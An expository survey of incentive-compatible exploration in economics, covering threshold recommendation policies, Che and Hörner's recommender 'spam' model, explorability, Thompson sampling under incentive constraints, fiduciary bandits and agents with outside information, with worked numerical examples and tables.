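The second agent is hard to persuade because it knows that nobody has tried option 2 before it. If it thought it might be the fifth or sixth agent, it would think the advice more likely to be based on an earlier agent's trial. Kremer and colleagues therefore ask what happens when agents know only roughly where they are in line. Drivers, for example, may know whether they are setting out before, during or after rush hour, but not how many others left before them.

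The line of agents is divided into blocks. Each agent knows its block but considers every place within it equally likely. The expected gain from tested advice now has to be at least as large as the expected loss from exploring when both are averaged across the block, rather than for each agent separately.

The best policy still uses thresholds, but only the first agent in each block explores. If a planner had spread the exploration over several agents in a block, it could shift all of it to the first without changing the block's total expected loss from exploring. The others would then get tested advice sooner, which would make the recommendations more attractive to agents who don't know their place.

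Even a little uncertainty about the agents' places in the order lets the planner induce much more exploration. If the second and third agents in the example don't know which of them came first, the planner can have the second agent try option 2 whenever R1 is at most 2.80, instead of at most 1. If agents 2 to 6 don't know which of those five places they hold, the planner can send the second agent to option 2 whatever R1 is. The second agent loses 2 on average, but the four after it gain 0.60 each, or 2.40 in total, so an agent who could be any of the five expects to gain by following the recommendation.

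Kremer and colleagues prove that merging neighboring blocks always improves the best achievable result. If all agents are in a single block, the planner can reach the first-best, because an agent who might be anywhere in the line expects the line's average payoff, so the agent and the planner both want to maximize that average.

This gives agents a reason to find out their place in the order. In the five-agent block, the second agent would refuse option 2 if it learned its place. Kremer and colleagues point out that agents might spend time or money trying to learn this, and that a planner worried about the waste could instead use the thresholds for known places. Agents would then explore more slowly, but they would gain nothing by investigating their place.

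More recent work uses the same uncertainty to relax other assumptions. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) starts from a resemblance between incentive compatibility and swap regret, a standard measure of a learning algorithm's performance (unrelated to the swaps in the proof above). Swap regret is how much better the algorithm would have done by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. If it is low, agents who were told "option 2" could not, as a group, have done much better by choosing option 1. Swap regret averages over all the rounds in which the algorithm made that recommendation, whereas the classic condition must hold in each round separately. Only the average matters to an agent who doesn't know its round. Agents may know the time of day, as long as they are unsure how many others the planner has already served.

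### Where money would do the most good

Kremer and colleagues end by asking how a planner should spend any money it has. They conclude that the planner should spend it all on the second agent and leave the policy for everyone else unchanged. The second agent is the first who could usefully try option 2, so getting it to explore in more cases lets all later agents benefit from the result sooner. The advice holds even if the planner raises the money through taxes that reduce efficiency.

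With a large enough budget, the planner can reach the first-best by paying the second agent to explore whenever a planner who could give orders would want it to. In the example, a payment of 2 would be enough to make the second agent try option 2 whatever option 1 had paid, because 2 is the difference between the two prior means. But this would raise the total payoff of a long line of agents by only 0.23, the amount lost to the delay. The second agent receives the payment, so it is not a loss to society, but raising the money through taxes might be. If each unit of tax revenue destroyed more than about 0.12 units of value elsewhere, a planner choosing between paying the full 2 and paying nothing would do better to rely on recommendations alone.

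## Recommending a new product to a stream of users

In Kremer and colleagues' main model, one trial reveals everything about an option, so the planner needs only one explorer. A new film or song needs more, because many users leave no feedback and the rest differ in taste. Che and Hörner (2018) studied such products in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*. In their model, the more people use a good product, the sooner evidence that it is good tends to arrive, and the planner must decide how many people to send to a product while there is still no evidence. They call a recommendation made without such evidence "spam", though "unwarranted recommendation" is a more neutral name.

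### A film platform with two groups of viewers

Their introductory example has two periods. A film is worth 1 to a viewer if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Doing something else is worth c, so people watch only if they think the film is good with probability at least c. Before the first group of viewers arrives, the platform does its own research, which finds proof with probability ρ₀ if the film is good and finds nothing if it is bad. If a share α of the first group then watches a good film, the platform gets proof with probability α before an equally large second group arrives.

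Suppose the prior probability p₀ that a film is good is 0.6, the cost is 2/3 and ρ₀ is 1/4. Without further information, nobody watches. Take 140 such films, 84 good and 56 bad. Research identifies 21 of the good ones. Of the other 119, 63 are good and 56 are bad, so each is good with a probability of only 0.53.

An honest platform recommends just the 21 proven films. A viewer gains 1/3 from each, or 7 in total. Suppose the platform also recommends each of the 119 unproven films to a randomly chosen share α of viewers. Someone who watched all 119 would lose 119 × 2/3 − 63, or 16⅓, so a viewer who follows every recommendation expects 7 − 16⅓ × α. This reaches zero when α is 3/7, the largest share that viewers will tolerate. In general, the limit is

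α̂ = (1 − c)ρ₀p₀ / [c(1 − ρ₀p₀) − p₀(1 − ρ₀)]

The numerator is the expected gain from proven films, and the denominator is the expected loss from watching every unproven one.

At this limit, a viewer receives 72 recommendations on average, for the 21 proven films and 51 of the others. Of those 51, 27 are good and 24 are bad. Counting the proven films, 48 of the 72 are good, so a recommended film is good with probability 2/3, which equals the cost of watching. If a larger share of the others were recommended, viewers would ignore all recommendations, including those for proven films.

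Whether the platform should use this capacity depends on how much it values the second group's payoffs. That group always gets honest advice because nobody comes after it. Suppose the platform multiplies its payoffs by 0.9.

| Policy | First group, per viewer | Second group, per viewer | Total, counting the second group at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 7 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Unwarranted recommendations to 3/7 of viewers | 0 | 16 | 14.4 |
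| First-best, if viewers had to obey | −9⅓ | 28 | 15.9 |

Unwarranted recommendations raise the total by 1.1. They lower the first group's payoff by 7 per viewer, but they reveal another 27 good films, which raises the second group's payoff by 9. If the discount factor on the second group's payoffs were below 7/9, the platform would do better to be honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, unwarranted recommendations are worthwhile only if the prior is at least 0.584, just below the 0.6 in this example.

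### How the policy changes over time

In the main model, users arrive continuously, and each decides once, on arrival, whether to use the product (the planner needs a different policy if users can postpone this decision). If the product is good, proof that it is good arrives at random at the rate λ(ρ + α), where α is the share of current users who try the product, ρ measures the planner's own research, and λ is the speed at which use and research produce proof. A bad product never produces news.

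The planner's belief p that the product is good jumps to 1 when proof arrives. Until then, it falls according to

dp/dt = −λ(ρ + α)p(1 − p)

A lack of news about the product is evidence that it isn't good. This evidence is stronger when more people are trying the product, because someone would probably have noticed if it were good.

Users don't see the planner's belief, but they can work out how likely it is that proof has arrived. Call this probability g. The planner's possible beliefs must average to the prior, so g + (1 − g)p = p₀. As p falls, g must rise. The planner recommends a proven product to everyone, and an unproven one to as many users as will still comply. For a prior below the cost, that share is

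α̂(p) = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)]

or 1 if the formula gives more. At p = 0.53, the belief about an unproven film in the example, it again gives 3/7.

Che and Hörner prove that the planner should use this whole capacity until its belief falls to a threshold p\*, and then stop all unwarranted recommendations. If the planner discounts the future at rate r, the threshold is

p\* = c × [1 − (1 − c) / (ρ + 1 − c + r/λ)]

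The table uses the prior and cost from the film example. The other values (ρ = 1/4, r = 1/10, λ = 4/5) come from a case that Che and Hörner plot. With these values, the threshold is 0.353.

| Time since release | Planner's belief if no proof has arrived | Chance that proof has arrived | Share of users who can get an unwarranted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.59 | 0.55 | 11% | 36% |
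| 0.95 | 0.50 | 20% | 50% |
| 1.27 | 0.45 | 27% | 58% |
| 1.57 | 0.40 | 33% | 63% |
| 1.85 | 0.353 | 38% | 66%, then none |

On the day of release, the planner can't have learned anything yet, so users know that any recommendation is unfounded and refuse it. Later, a recommendation might rest on proof that the product is good. Users can't tell whether it does, so the planner can increasingly recommend the product without proof to get them to try it. But the planner's own opinion of the product declines as long as it remains unproven. Exploration ends abruptly when the planner no longer thinks it worthwhile, even though users would still follow its recommendations.

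A planner who could give orders would have everyone try the product from the start, but would stop at the same belief as a planner who can only recommend it. At that threshold, the product is good with probability 0.353, so one more user who tries it loses 2/3 − 0.353, or 0.314, on average. But the trial may produce proof that benefits everyone who comes later. That benefit is also worth 0.314, after allowing for the chance that the planner's own research would have found the proof anyway. Neither number depends on whether users can refuse, because both planners learn only from their own research once exploration stops.

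With orders, the belief reaches the threshold sooner, at time 1.01 instead of 1.85. Both planners have equally strong evidence when they reach it, but the one without orders has relied more on its own research, and its users have explored about a fifth less. The welfare loss from this delay does not vanish, unlike the loss in Kremer and colleagues' model, which becomes negligible per agent when the line is long.

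If the prior is at or above the cost c, the planner can reach the first-best by recommending the product to everyone until its belief falls to p\*. Users learn nothing from the recommendation, so they keep their favorable prior and comply. Full disclosure would do worse, because users would see the belief decline and stop as soon as it fell below c.

### Why the planner needs evidence of its own

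Suppose the prior is below the cost and the planner does no research. Nobody tries the product at first, so no proof can arrive, and users know this. The planner's belief stays at p₀, the capacity formula gives zero, and exploration never begins. Exploration therefore depends on the planner's research, which makes the first few unwarranted recommendations credible. Users who follow them generate evidence, which makes the next recommendations more credible.

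Because the process is self-reinforcing, it can start with little initial research. In the example, the planner can send unwarranted recommendations to a third of users by time 0.54. With one-fiftieth as much research, reaching that point would take until about 2.2, only four times as long.

Che and Hörner's main example of such research is the music service Pandora, which employs musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. Hörner also mentioned the Michelin restaurant guide in *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics. The guide relies entirely on its own experts and needs no exploration by users. When Che and Hörner let the planner choose how much to spend on research, it spent the most at release, because the product then looks most promising, users can contribute least, and evidence has the longest time to make later recommendations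 credible.

Users who would try the product anyway can also serve as the seed. In a variant with two types of users, where a product suits one type or the other, the planner needs no separate research because it can start with the type that is already willing. If those users try the product and none reports that it suits them, it becomes more likely to suit the other type, and the planner eventually recommends it to them as well.

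### When everyone can see the recommendations

All this assumes that each user sees only their own recommendation, but ratings on Amazon or Yelp are public. If a planner publicly recommended a product to some users and not to others, everyone would conclude that the planner had no proof. Announcing an unwarranted recommendation at a scheduled time would also fail, because proof is very unlikely to arrive at exactly that moment.

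The planner can still induce exploration by starting an unwarranted campaign at a random time. When the product first gets a good public rating, users can't tell whether proof has just arrived or the planner has started such a campaign. Once a campaign begins, the planner recommends the product to everyone until its own belief falls to p\*. Users learn nothing new as the campaign continues, so those willing to comply at the start remain willing.

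The probability that a campaign has begun by a given time follows the same capacity formula as before, but uses the belief the planner would hold from its own research alone. Users contribute no evidence until the campaign starts, so this probability rises slowly. By time 0.95 in the example, it has reached 34 percent, whereas private recommendations could already reach half of all users. If no campaign has begun by time 5.06, the planner never starts one, and for an unproven product this happens about a third of the time. Exploration is slower on average and welfare is lower than with private recommendations.

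The disadvantage comes from the public record of past recommendations. If users could see only the current recommendation, a planner that wanted to reach one user in seven could divide time into very short intervals and recommend the product in a randomly chosen seventh of them. This would work almost as well as private messages.

### Other kinds of users and other kinds of news

Some people follow recommendations without asking why they received them. Suppose a fifth of users are naive in this way, the planner can't identify them, and it does no research of its own. The best policy is then to start by recommending the product to everybody. Sophisticated users ignore the recommendation, but naive users try the product and give the planner its first information about it. In the film example, once the belief that an unproven product is good has fallen from 0.60 to 0.58, the planner cuts its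 unwarranted recommendations from all users to a fifth of them. Sophisticated users then start to comply, and the share of users who receive these recommendations can grow again. The guarantee that nobody loses on average by obeying does not cover naive users, who pay 2/3 for a product that is good with probability 0.6.

If users don't know when the product was released, and it may stay on the market for long enough, the planner can reach the first-best, for the same reason that agents who don't know their place in line are easier to persuade. But if the planner doesn't know users' costs, it may be unable to persuade them at all. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, Che and Hörner (2015) prove that full disclosure is then the best policy when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

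The model so far covers good-news learning, in which the decisive signal is a success. In bad-news learning the decisive signal is a failure, such as the discovery that a product is dangerous. Che and Hörner allow both signals and consider the case where failures come to light faster than successes. The planner then grows more optimistic about the product as long as no news arrives. If the prior is low, the planner waits while its own research turns up nothing, and starts recommending only when its belief has risen far enough. In their example, with a prior of 0.29 and a cost of 0.5, a planner who could give orders would start when its belief reached 0.34. A planner who has to persuade users may wait longer, because it can induce only limited exploration once it starts, which makes starting less valuable.

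Pooling still works only if the planner sometimes receives good news. If decisive successes never occurred, the capacity formula for this case would give zero at any belief below the cost. The planner could know at best that nothing had gone wrong so far, and users could learn no more than that from a recommendation. They would comply only when this was reason enough to try the product.

Most reviews are inconclusive. In *Information Design for Social Learning on a Recommendation Platform*, Lyu (2024) therefore lets every trial produce a signal that only raises or lowers the platform's belief that the product is good. The product has a fixed lifetime, and the platform starts with some private information, without which exploration might never begin. Lyu proves that the best policy sets a minimum belief for recommending the product at each age, and that this minimum typically falls and then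 rises. It starts high because users distrust early recommendations, falls as the platform becomes better informed, and rises near the end because few users remain to benefit from another trial.

This allows a pattern that cannot occur in Che and Hörner's model. A bad early review may push the belief below the standard, and the platform then suspends its recommendations. A few periods later, the standard may have fallen below the belief, and the platform resumes recommending the product even though nobody has learned anything new about it. The suspension saves the limited trust of early users for products that look more promising.

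### What stops the planner from recommending too much

These policies work only if users believe the planner will stick to them. In the example of the 140 films, suppose first-group viewers trust the platform to recommend each unproven film to only 3/7 of them. The platform could then raise the total from 14.4 to 15.9 by recommending every film to everyone. It is tempted to do this even though it cares only about viewers' welfare, because it counts the second group's gains, which the first group ignores.

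Viewers who expect this will ignore recommendations and watch nothing, including the 21 proven films. The first group then gets 0 and the second gets 7, for a total of 6.3. This is less than half the total under full disclosure, so a planner that cannot commit to a policy would be better off if a rule forced it to be honest.

Commercial motives make the problem worse. Che and Hörner mention a class action alleging that LinkedIn took addresses from its users' email accounts and sent repeated invitations in their names. LinkedIn settled for $13 million. Lyu considers a platform that earns a commission on each sale but can still commit to a policy. Early in a product's life, the commission changes nothing, because users' distrust already limits what the platform can recommend. Later, when users would accept more recommendations than a benevolent platform wants to make, the biased platform lowers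 its standard for recommending the product.

Che and Hörner suggest that a platform with many products could build a reputation by limiting how many it recommends. In the example, each viewer should receive about 72 recommendations out of 140, and a viewer who received 140 would know that the platform had cheated. The benevolent platform would also use such a quota well, since a proven film is worth far more to viewers than an unproven one. But a quota limits only the number of recommendations, so a platform that took money to promote particular films could stay within it and still recommend the wrong ones.

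Theoretical results are mixed on whether reputation can replace commitment. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) examined a patient sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers and has only its future credibility to lose. They found that reputation fully replaces commitment only if receivers can monitor the sender's past conduct perfectly and the best policy assigns one definite message to each circumstance. Kremer and colleagues' thresholds meet the second condition, but recommending a film to a random 3/7 of viewers does not, at least as a single viewer experiences it. Monitoring is also difficult. A third of recommended films are bad even when the platform keeps its promise, so one bad film doesn't show that the platform broke it.

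A longer record would reveal more, because the share of good films among the platform's recommendations would fall from 67 to 60 percent if it recommended everything. Best and Quigley (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in the published version of *Persuasion for the Long Run*. When the full record of past accuracy is public, maintaining credibility often requires punishments that lower the sender's payoff, but publishing only coarse summary statistics can support the sender's preferred policy without that loss. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) finds that reputation can also sustain some persuasion policies if lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. These results concern persuasion in general, and a recommendation platform has more to lose because it also stops learning when users don't trust it.

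The alternative is to give the planner less discretion. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach because users would need detailed knowledge of the algorithm to check a recommendation policy. The planner shows each new user the reviews of some earlier users instead of making a recommendation. It chooses those earlier users before any results arrive, and it can publish this plan.

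In the simplest version, the planner divides early users into many small groups. Members of a group see all earlier reviews from their own group only, while later users see all the reviews. In some groups, the option that looks best happens to do badly at first, so the next members try another. Together, the groups collect enough evidence on every option to guide later users. A more elaborate version achieves essentially the best regret rate that any bandit algorithm can guarantee. Nobody selects reviews based on their content, so users can take them at face value, and an auditor could check whether the platform had followed its plan.

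This procedure removes much of the temptation, but it relies on luck to produce exploration. In simulations with two options, Immorlica and colleagues found that groups explored much less when users' initial beliefs were stronger. The procedure would not help with the 140 films, because the alternative to watching always has the same value, and a run of bad experiences could not make that alternative look worse. A group without evidence would therefore never try a film that is good with probability 0.6 and costs 2/3 to watch.

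## Which options can be explored, at what cost, and who bears it

An option is explorable if agents have a positive chance of trying it under some incentive-compatible policy. A planner can induce agents to explore an option only if some possible evidence would make them want to try it. Otherwise, agents would know that any recommendation to try it was exploratory, and no message could persuade them to follow it.

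Suppose the two options are independent and the planner learns only from agents' results. If m₂ is the prior mean of option 2, then option 2 is explorable only if

Pr(μ₁ < m₂) > 0

so option 1 must have some chance of being worse than option 2 is expected to be. Suppose option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so m₂ is 0.4. If option 1 pays either 0.2 or 0.8, option 2 is explorable. If option 1 pays either 0.45 or 0.55, its mean is still 0.5, but nobody will ever try option 2. A planner who could give orders would have one agent try it, and later agents would then average 0.7. Agents who are free to refuse get 0.5 forever. The chance of a payoff of 1 makes no difference to them, because the first explorer cares only about the mean.

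Slivkins proves that the condition is necessary by considering the agents in order. Until one of them tries option 2, the planner has only results from option 1. If none of those results could make option 2 look better, a recommendation of option 2 can't either, whatever combination of results might have led to it. The agent therefore refuses, and the planner still has only results from option 1 when the next agent arrives. Che and Hörner's film platform could avoid this problem only because it did its own research.

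When the options are related, the condition for exploring option 2 is that some number of results from option 1 could make option 2 look better. A low payoff from option 1 may not be enough. Suppose two restaurants belong to the same chain. The first is worth 0.3 or 0.7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.3 less or 0.1 more than the first. The second has a prior mean of 0.4, so it would be explorable if the two were independent. But if the first turns out to be worth 0.3, diners expect only 0.2 from the second. A low result for the first restaurant lowers their expectations of the second by the same amount, so they never have a reason to switch.

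### Random payoffs and many options

With random payoffs, the planner may need several results before it has an honest reason to recommend option 2. Suppose option 1's success rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and each use shows only a success or a failure. One failure lowers its expected success rate to 0.32, which is below the mean of an option at 0.4 but not one at 0.3. The planner needs at least two results to favor the option at 0.3, because two failures lower the estimate to 0.24.

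Mansour and colleagues therefore send a fixed number of agents to option 1 before they start hiding one explorer in each group. The group size L must satisfy

L ≥ 1 + (m₁ − m₂) / A

where m₁ is the prior mean of option 1 and A is the average gain from honest advice to switch. If m₂ is 0.4, a planner with one result needs groups of four, and a planner with two results needs groups of three. If m₂ is 0.3, two results allow groups of 11. Groups never need to grow, because A can't fall as the planner learns more.

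With more than two options, the planner explores them one at a time. It collects results for option 1, then sends most agents to whichever option now looks best and hides explorers of option 2 among them. If option 1 has done badly, option 2 may be the one that looks best, so an agent sent there may not be exploring. Once the planner has results for option 2, it again sends most agents to the option that looks best and hides explorers of option 3 among them. An agent sent to option 3 must prefer it to every other option, so there must be some chance that all the earlier options have done badly.

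After these contests, the planner can run any bandit algorithm. In each new group of L agents, one random agent takes the option that the algorithm selects, and the others take the option that looks best. The algorithm learns only from those random agents, so it runs at 1/L of its normal speed. It also does not have to aim for high payoffs. Mansour and colleagues mention a planner that wants to identify the worst options so that legislation can remove them.

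The contests explore the options in order of their prior means. Cohen and Mansour show that this order is also optimal in a restricted model with fixed payoffs, where the favorite's payoff is −1, 0 or 1 and every other option's is −1 or 1. In the hard case, the favorite's payoff is 0 and all the other options have negative means. The optimal policy then finishes exploring each option before starting on a less promising one. It randomly picks a different possible explorer for each option. It also finishes exploring as early as possible.

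Most of these methods require the planner to know the agents' prior exactly. Mansour and colleagues also give a version in which the planner needs only the ranking of the options by prior mean, a rough estimate of the lowest prior mean, and an upper bound on how much data is needed given the agents' beliefs. Agents may then hold different priors as long as they agree on the ranking. If the planner sets the bound too high, agents still comply, but exploration takes longer.

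### The rate of regret and the size of the constants

Suppose a bandit algorithm's regret after n rounds is c√n. With agents in groups of L, the planner's regret after t agents is at most L × c√(t/L), or √L × c√t, plus a fixed amount for the contests. Regret still grows with the square root of the number of agents, which is the best possible rate. But groups of 100 can make it ten times as large, and L has no upper limit that holds for all priors. If an option has ten rivals and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of disappointing, all ten disappoint once in ten billion cases, so groups could need billions of members.

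Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, asked how much of this cost is unavoidable. Part of their answer is a lower bound on the number of agents, T, that a planner needs to guarantee one trial of option 2:

T ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)] / E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)]

The combined expected gain of all agents sent to option 2 can't be negative, or some of them would refuse to go. At least one agent must try option 2 even when it is worse, and at most T agents can benefit when it is better. So T times the average advantage of option 2 must be at least as large as the average loss from a single trial.

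In Kremer and colleagues' example, this gives 2.6 / 0.6, or 4.3, so the planner needs at least five agents. Their threshold policy needs six. The minimum grows quickly as agents' beliefs become firmer. Suppose option 1's advantage over option 2 follows a bell curve centered on 0.2. The planner then needs at least 14 agents if the standard deviation is 0.2, 237 if it is 0.1, and about 560,000 if it is 0.05. Halving the standard deviation corresponds to roughly four times as much prior evidence.

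Sellke and Slivkins find the same pattern for several standard families of priors. The number of agents required grows exponentially with the strength of agents' beliefs, measured by how many observations those beliefs are worth. But when agents know only one option well, the number grows only polynomially with the strength of their beliefs about that option. Testing a new drug against an established one is therefore much easier than testing a second established drug that everyone believes is worse.

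The number of options matters less than the billion-member groups suggest. Sellke and Slivkins designed a procedure in which the chance of exploration compounds. At first, the planner may have only a tiny chance of getting an option tried. But later agents know the option might have been tried and that a recommendation may rest on real results, so they will accept a slightly larger chance of being an explorer. If the chance starts at one in a million and grows by 1 percent per phase, it reaches certainty after about 1,400 phases.

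With this procedure, the number of agents needed grows only polynomially with the number of options, provided every option might turn out better than the highest prior mean. Otherwise it can grow exponentially. Suppose many options have a prior mean of 0.6 and one can never yield a reward above 0.5. An agent sent to the capped option could instead pick one of the others at random. The capped option is the better choice only if the others are unusually bad on average, which becomes exponentially less likely as their number grows.

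They also prove that, for independent options and all but a few degenerate priors, an option is explorable exactly when each rival has some chance of being worse than the option's prior mean. The planner can drop the options that fail this test and be sure to try all the others within a fixed time.

### When Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible

Thompson sampling is a widely used bandit algorithm from 1933. In each round, it draws one possible set of average payoffs from the current posterior and picks the option that is best in that draw. The probability that it picks an option therefore equals the probability that the option is best, given the results so far.

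Before any results arrive, Thompson sampling's random draw contains no information about the options. An agent told to take option 2 would therefore refuse if option 1 had the higher prior mean. If all prior means are equal, the agent is indifferent, and Sellke and Slivkins prove that Thompson sampling is then incentive-compatible from the start, since new results can only give agents more reason to follow its recommendations.

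If the means differ, the planner must first collect N results for each option, where

N = C × log(1/δ) / ε²

C is a constant. Each ordered pair of options has an average amount by which the first beats the second, counting zero when it doesn't, and ε is the smallest of these averages. Each option also has a prior probability of being the best, and δ is the smallest of these probabilities. If the planner had perfect knowledge, Thompson sampling would always recommend the best option, and agents would gladly comply. With N results, the planner's estimates are accurate enough that agents still gain by complying. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving ε requires four times as many results.

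If the options' priors come from a fixed finite set, N grows at most in proportion to the number of options. For a common family of priors with limited strength, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to pay for its initial trials. With logarithmic growth, the fee would rise very slowly as more restaurants joined.

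The planner must fix the date of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal how earlier trials had gone, and agents might stop complying.

Under the group method, the prior can multiply regret for as long as the planner keeps learning. With Thompson sampling, the planner has to collect initial data only once, and then does as well as a standard algorithm with no incentive problem. Collecting that data may still take an enormous number of agents. In the bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 0.05, the planner could not guarantee even one trial with 500,000 agents.

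### Options described by many features

The results on Thompson sampling assume that trying one option reveals nothing about the others. But many real options share features, so trying one can give information about others. Exercise programs, for example, might differ in length, intensity and dozens of other features, with each program's payoff equal to a weighted sum of its features. The weights are unknown, and each trial gives noisy information about them. This is a linear bandit problem, and its difficulty depends on the number of features, d.

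Earlier work by Sellke showed that Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible here too, at least approximately, once there is enough initial data, but that collecting this data can take a number of agents exponential in d. In *Geometry Meets Incentives*, Schiffer and Sellke (2025) prove that a polynomial number is enough if the available options fill a ball, so that the planner can adjust a program slightly in any direction. Every direction must have some chance of a clearly positive payoff, which plays the same role as the explorability condition. The number of agents depends only on the logarithm of that chance, so it stays polynomial even if the chance is exponentially small in d.

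If agents must choose from a fixed list of programs, weak evidence usually doesn't change which one they prefer, so nobody tries anything different. But if programs can be adjusted continuously, the same evidence shifts the ideal program slightly. The planner uses that shift to learn a little about an unexplored feature, and can then justify a shift twice as large. A shift that starts at one part in 2¹⁰⁰ needs about 100 doublings to reach full size.

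Assuming that the actions form a ball is restrictive, since a catalog of separate products doesn't satisfy it. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes but have not proved it. Their procedure for collecting the data is exactly incentive-compatible, but the guarantee becomes approximate once the planner switches to Thompson sampling, so an agent might then gain a small amount by disobeying.

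### Who bears the loss

Under all these policies, some agents accept a worse option for the benefit of others. The group method chooses them at random, so everyone in a group faces the same risk. Paying people to explore instead could put more of the risk on poorer people. Mansour and colleagues note that paying people to join a medical trial may attract poorer patients, though they raise this as a source of biased data.

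In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) object that agents may see exploratory recommendations as a betrayal of trust, because the planner sometimes expects its advice to leave them worse off. Mansour and colleagues are also correct that experimentation lowers nobody's expected payoff, because they calculate that payoff from what the agent knows, whereas Bahar and colleagues calculate it from what the planner knows.

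The strictest standard Bahar and colleagues consider comes from the legal duty of a fiduciary, who must use everything they know in the client's interest. A planner held to this standard always recommends the option that looks best, so it learns little. Bahar and colleagues suggest that banking and health care may require this standard, although Mansour and colleagues propose medical trials as one of the main applications of their work.

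For other settings, they propose a compromise called ex-ante individual rationality. The planner may choose among options by lottery, but the lottery's expected value, given everything the planner knows, must be at least that of the agent's default option. A stricter version, ex-post individual rationality, applies the same test to each option the lottery might select.

In the example, three options have fixed payoffs with prior means of 15, 10 and 5. The first agent tries option 1, the default.

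| Standard | Permitted next if option 1 paid 8 | Permitted next if option 1 paid 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | Option 2 | Option 1 |
| Ex-post rationality | Option 1 or 2 | Option 1 |
| Ex-ante rationality | Also option 3, with a chance of up to 40% | Option 1 |
| Incentive compatibility alone | Any option, if agents who don't know the result will comply | Any option, on the same condition |

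The 40 percent limit comes from a lottery between options 2 and 3 whose expected payoff equals the default's certain 8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8). An agent who draws option 3 then expects only 5, and the planner knows this. The ex-post rule would prevent this, but "ex post" here means after the draw, not after the payoff, so an agent sent to option 2 under any of these rules may still receive nothing.

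Lotteries let the planner use promising options to make up for unpromising ones. If the planner tried option 2 first and got 7, it could never try option 3, because nothing would be left to balance the expected loss. If the lottery selects option 3 first, option 2 remains available afterwards. Bahar and colleagues' algorithm takes this into account when it plans the order of trials. Their version for agents who can refuse sometimes sends agents to the default even though an untried option looks better, to save that option for a later lottery.

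The loss from these protections depends heavily on the prior. Suppose there are many options, each with a payoff drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the default is only slightly better in expectation. With enough trials, the planner could find an option worth almost 1. Under the ex-ante rule, it can do this only when the default's payoff is below about one half. Otherwise it must stay with the default, whose payoff then averages 0.75. The overall average is 0.875, about an eighth less than the planner could achieve without the rule. The loss can be far greater under other priors. With 100 options and payoffs from 0 to 100, Bahar and colleagues construct a prior under which the best unrestricted policy earns at least 63 times as much.

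With only two options of fixed payoff, the ex-ante rule produces no more exploration than full disclosure, because there is no third option to offset the loss. The planner may try option 2 only if its mean is at least option 1's payoff, and a fully informed agent would then try it anyway. In Kremer and colleagues' example, the rule would raise the expected payoffs of agents 2 to 6 by less than 1 in total compared with the threshold policy. Each agent from the seventh on would get about 2.25 instead of 2.60, a total loss of about 345 for the 994 such agents in a line of 1,000.

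## Agents who have information the planner does not control

The policies described so far work because agents learn about the past only from the planner. In practice, drivers listen to traffic reports, diners ask friends who have tried a restaurant, and AI developers may hear about each other's test results. An agent who knows from another source that option 1 has done well has good reason to refuse option 2, even if the planner recommends it. How much this weakens the policies depends on which agents have outside information and whether the planner knows they have it.

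### When half the agents have seen the results

In an example from Chakarov and colleagues, each option pays the same amount every time it is chosen. Option 1's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and option 2's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The prior means are therefore 0.5 and 0.4.

If agents know only what the planner tells them, three agents are enough to try both options. The first takes option 1. The planner recommends option 2 to the second agent if option 1 paid less than 0.799, because option 1 pays just under 0.4 on average in those cases. The third agent tries option 2 in the remaining cases and expects to gain about 0.18 by following a recommendation to take it.

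Suppose each agent has a 50 percent chance of seeing all earlier choices and payoffs. If the planner knows which agents are informed, it can recommend whatever looks best given the record to those agents and use the original policy on the others. Each step of that policy then takes two agents on average instead of one.

If the planner doesn't know who is informed, it has to send both kinds of agent the same message. A recommendation is incentive-compatible only if every agent who might receive it would follow it. If option 1 yielded 0.7, for example, an informed agent would refuse to switch to option 2, whose expected reward is 0.4. The same is true whenever option 1 yielded more than 0.4, so in those cases the planner can recommend only option 1, and nobody ever tries option 2.

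With probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, option 1 pays more than 0.4 and option 2 would have paid 1. In that case agents lose 0.3 each on average, so the expected loss is 0.072 per agent, regardless of the number of agents. Full disclosure would do equally well, so the planner gains nothing from being able to withhold results.

### Letting some agents refuse

This failure comes from requiring everyone to obey. Chakarov and colleagues instead assume only that agents avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. The definition doesn't use a single set of probabilities because an agent may be unable to tell how earlier agents broke ties or used their private information.

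In the example, the planner can now recommend option 2 even though informed agents will refuse it. The planner repeats the recommendation until an uninformed agent accepts. On average, option 2 gets its first trial after 2.8 agents, compared with 2.2 if nobody sees the record.

Chakarov and colleagues assume in their proof that an uninformed agent is willing to comply at whichever step the policy has reached, but they overlook that a refusal is informative. If the second agent refused option 2, it must have seen that option 1 yielded more than 0.4, and a third agent who knew this would also refuse. The policy still works because an uninformed third agent can't tell whether there was a refusal. Averaging over the possibilities, that agent expects to gain about 0.03, instead of 0.18, by taking option 2 when told to.

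This small gain disappears if more than about 64 percent of agents are informed. The planner must then wait longer before it explores the cases where option 1 paid the most. If 90 percent are informed, for example, it should wait until the seventh agent to explore the cases where option 1 paid more than 0.799. By then, an uninformed agent thinks it likely enough that someone has already tried option 2. No message helps if everyone is informed.

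| Who sees past results | Chance that someone tries option 2 | Average payoff in a long line |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0.70 |
| Half, and the planner knows who | 100% | 0.70 |
| Half, privately, and everyone must be willing to obey | 40% | 0.63 |
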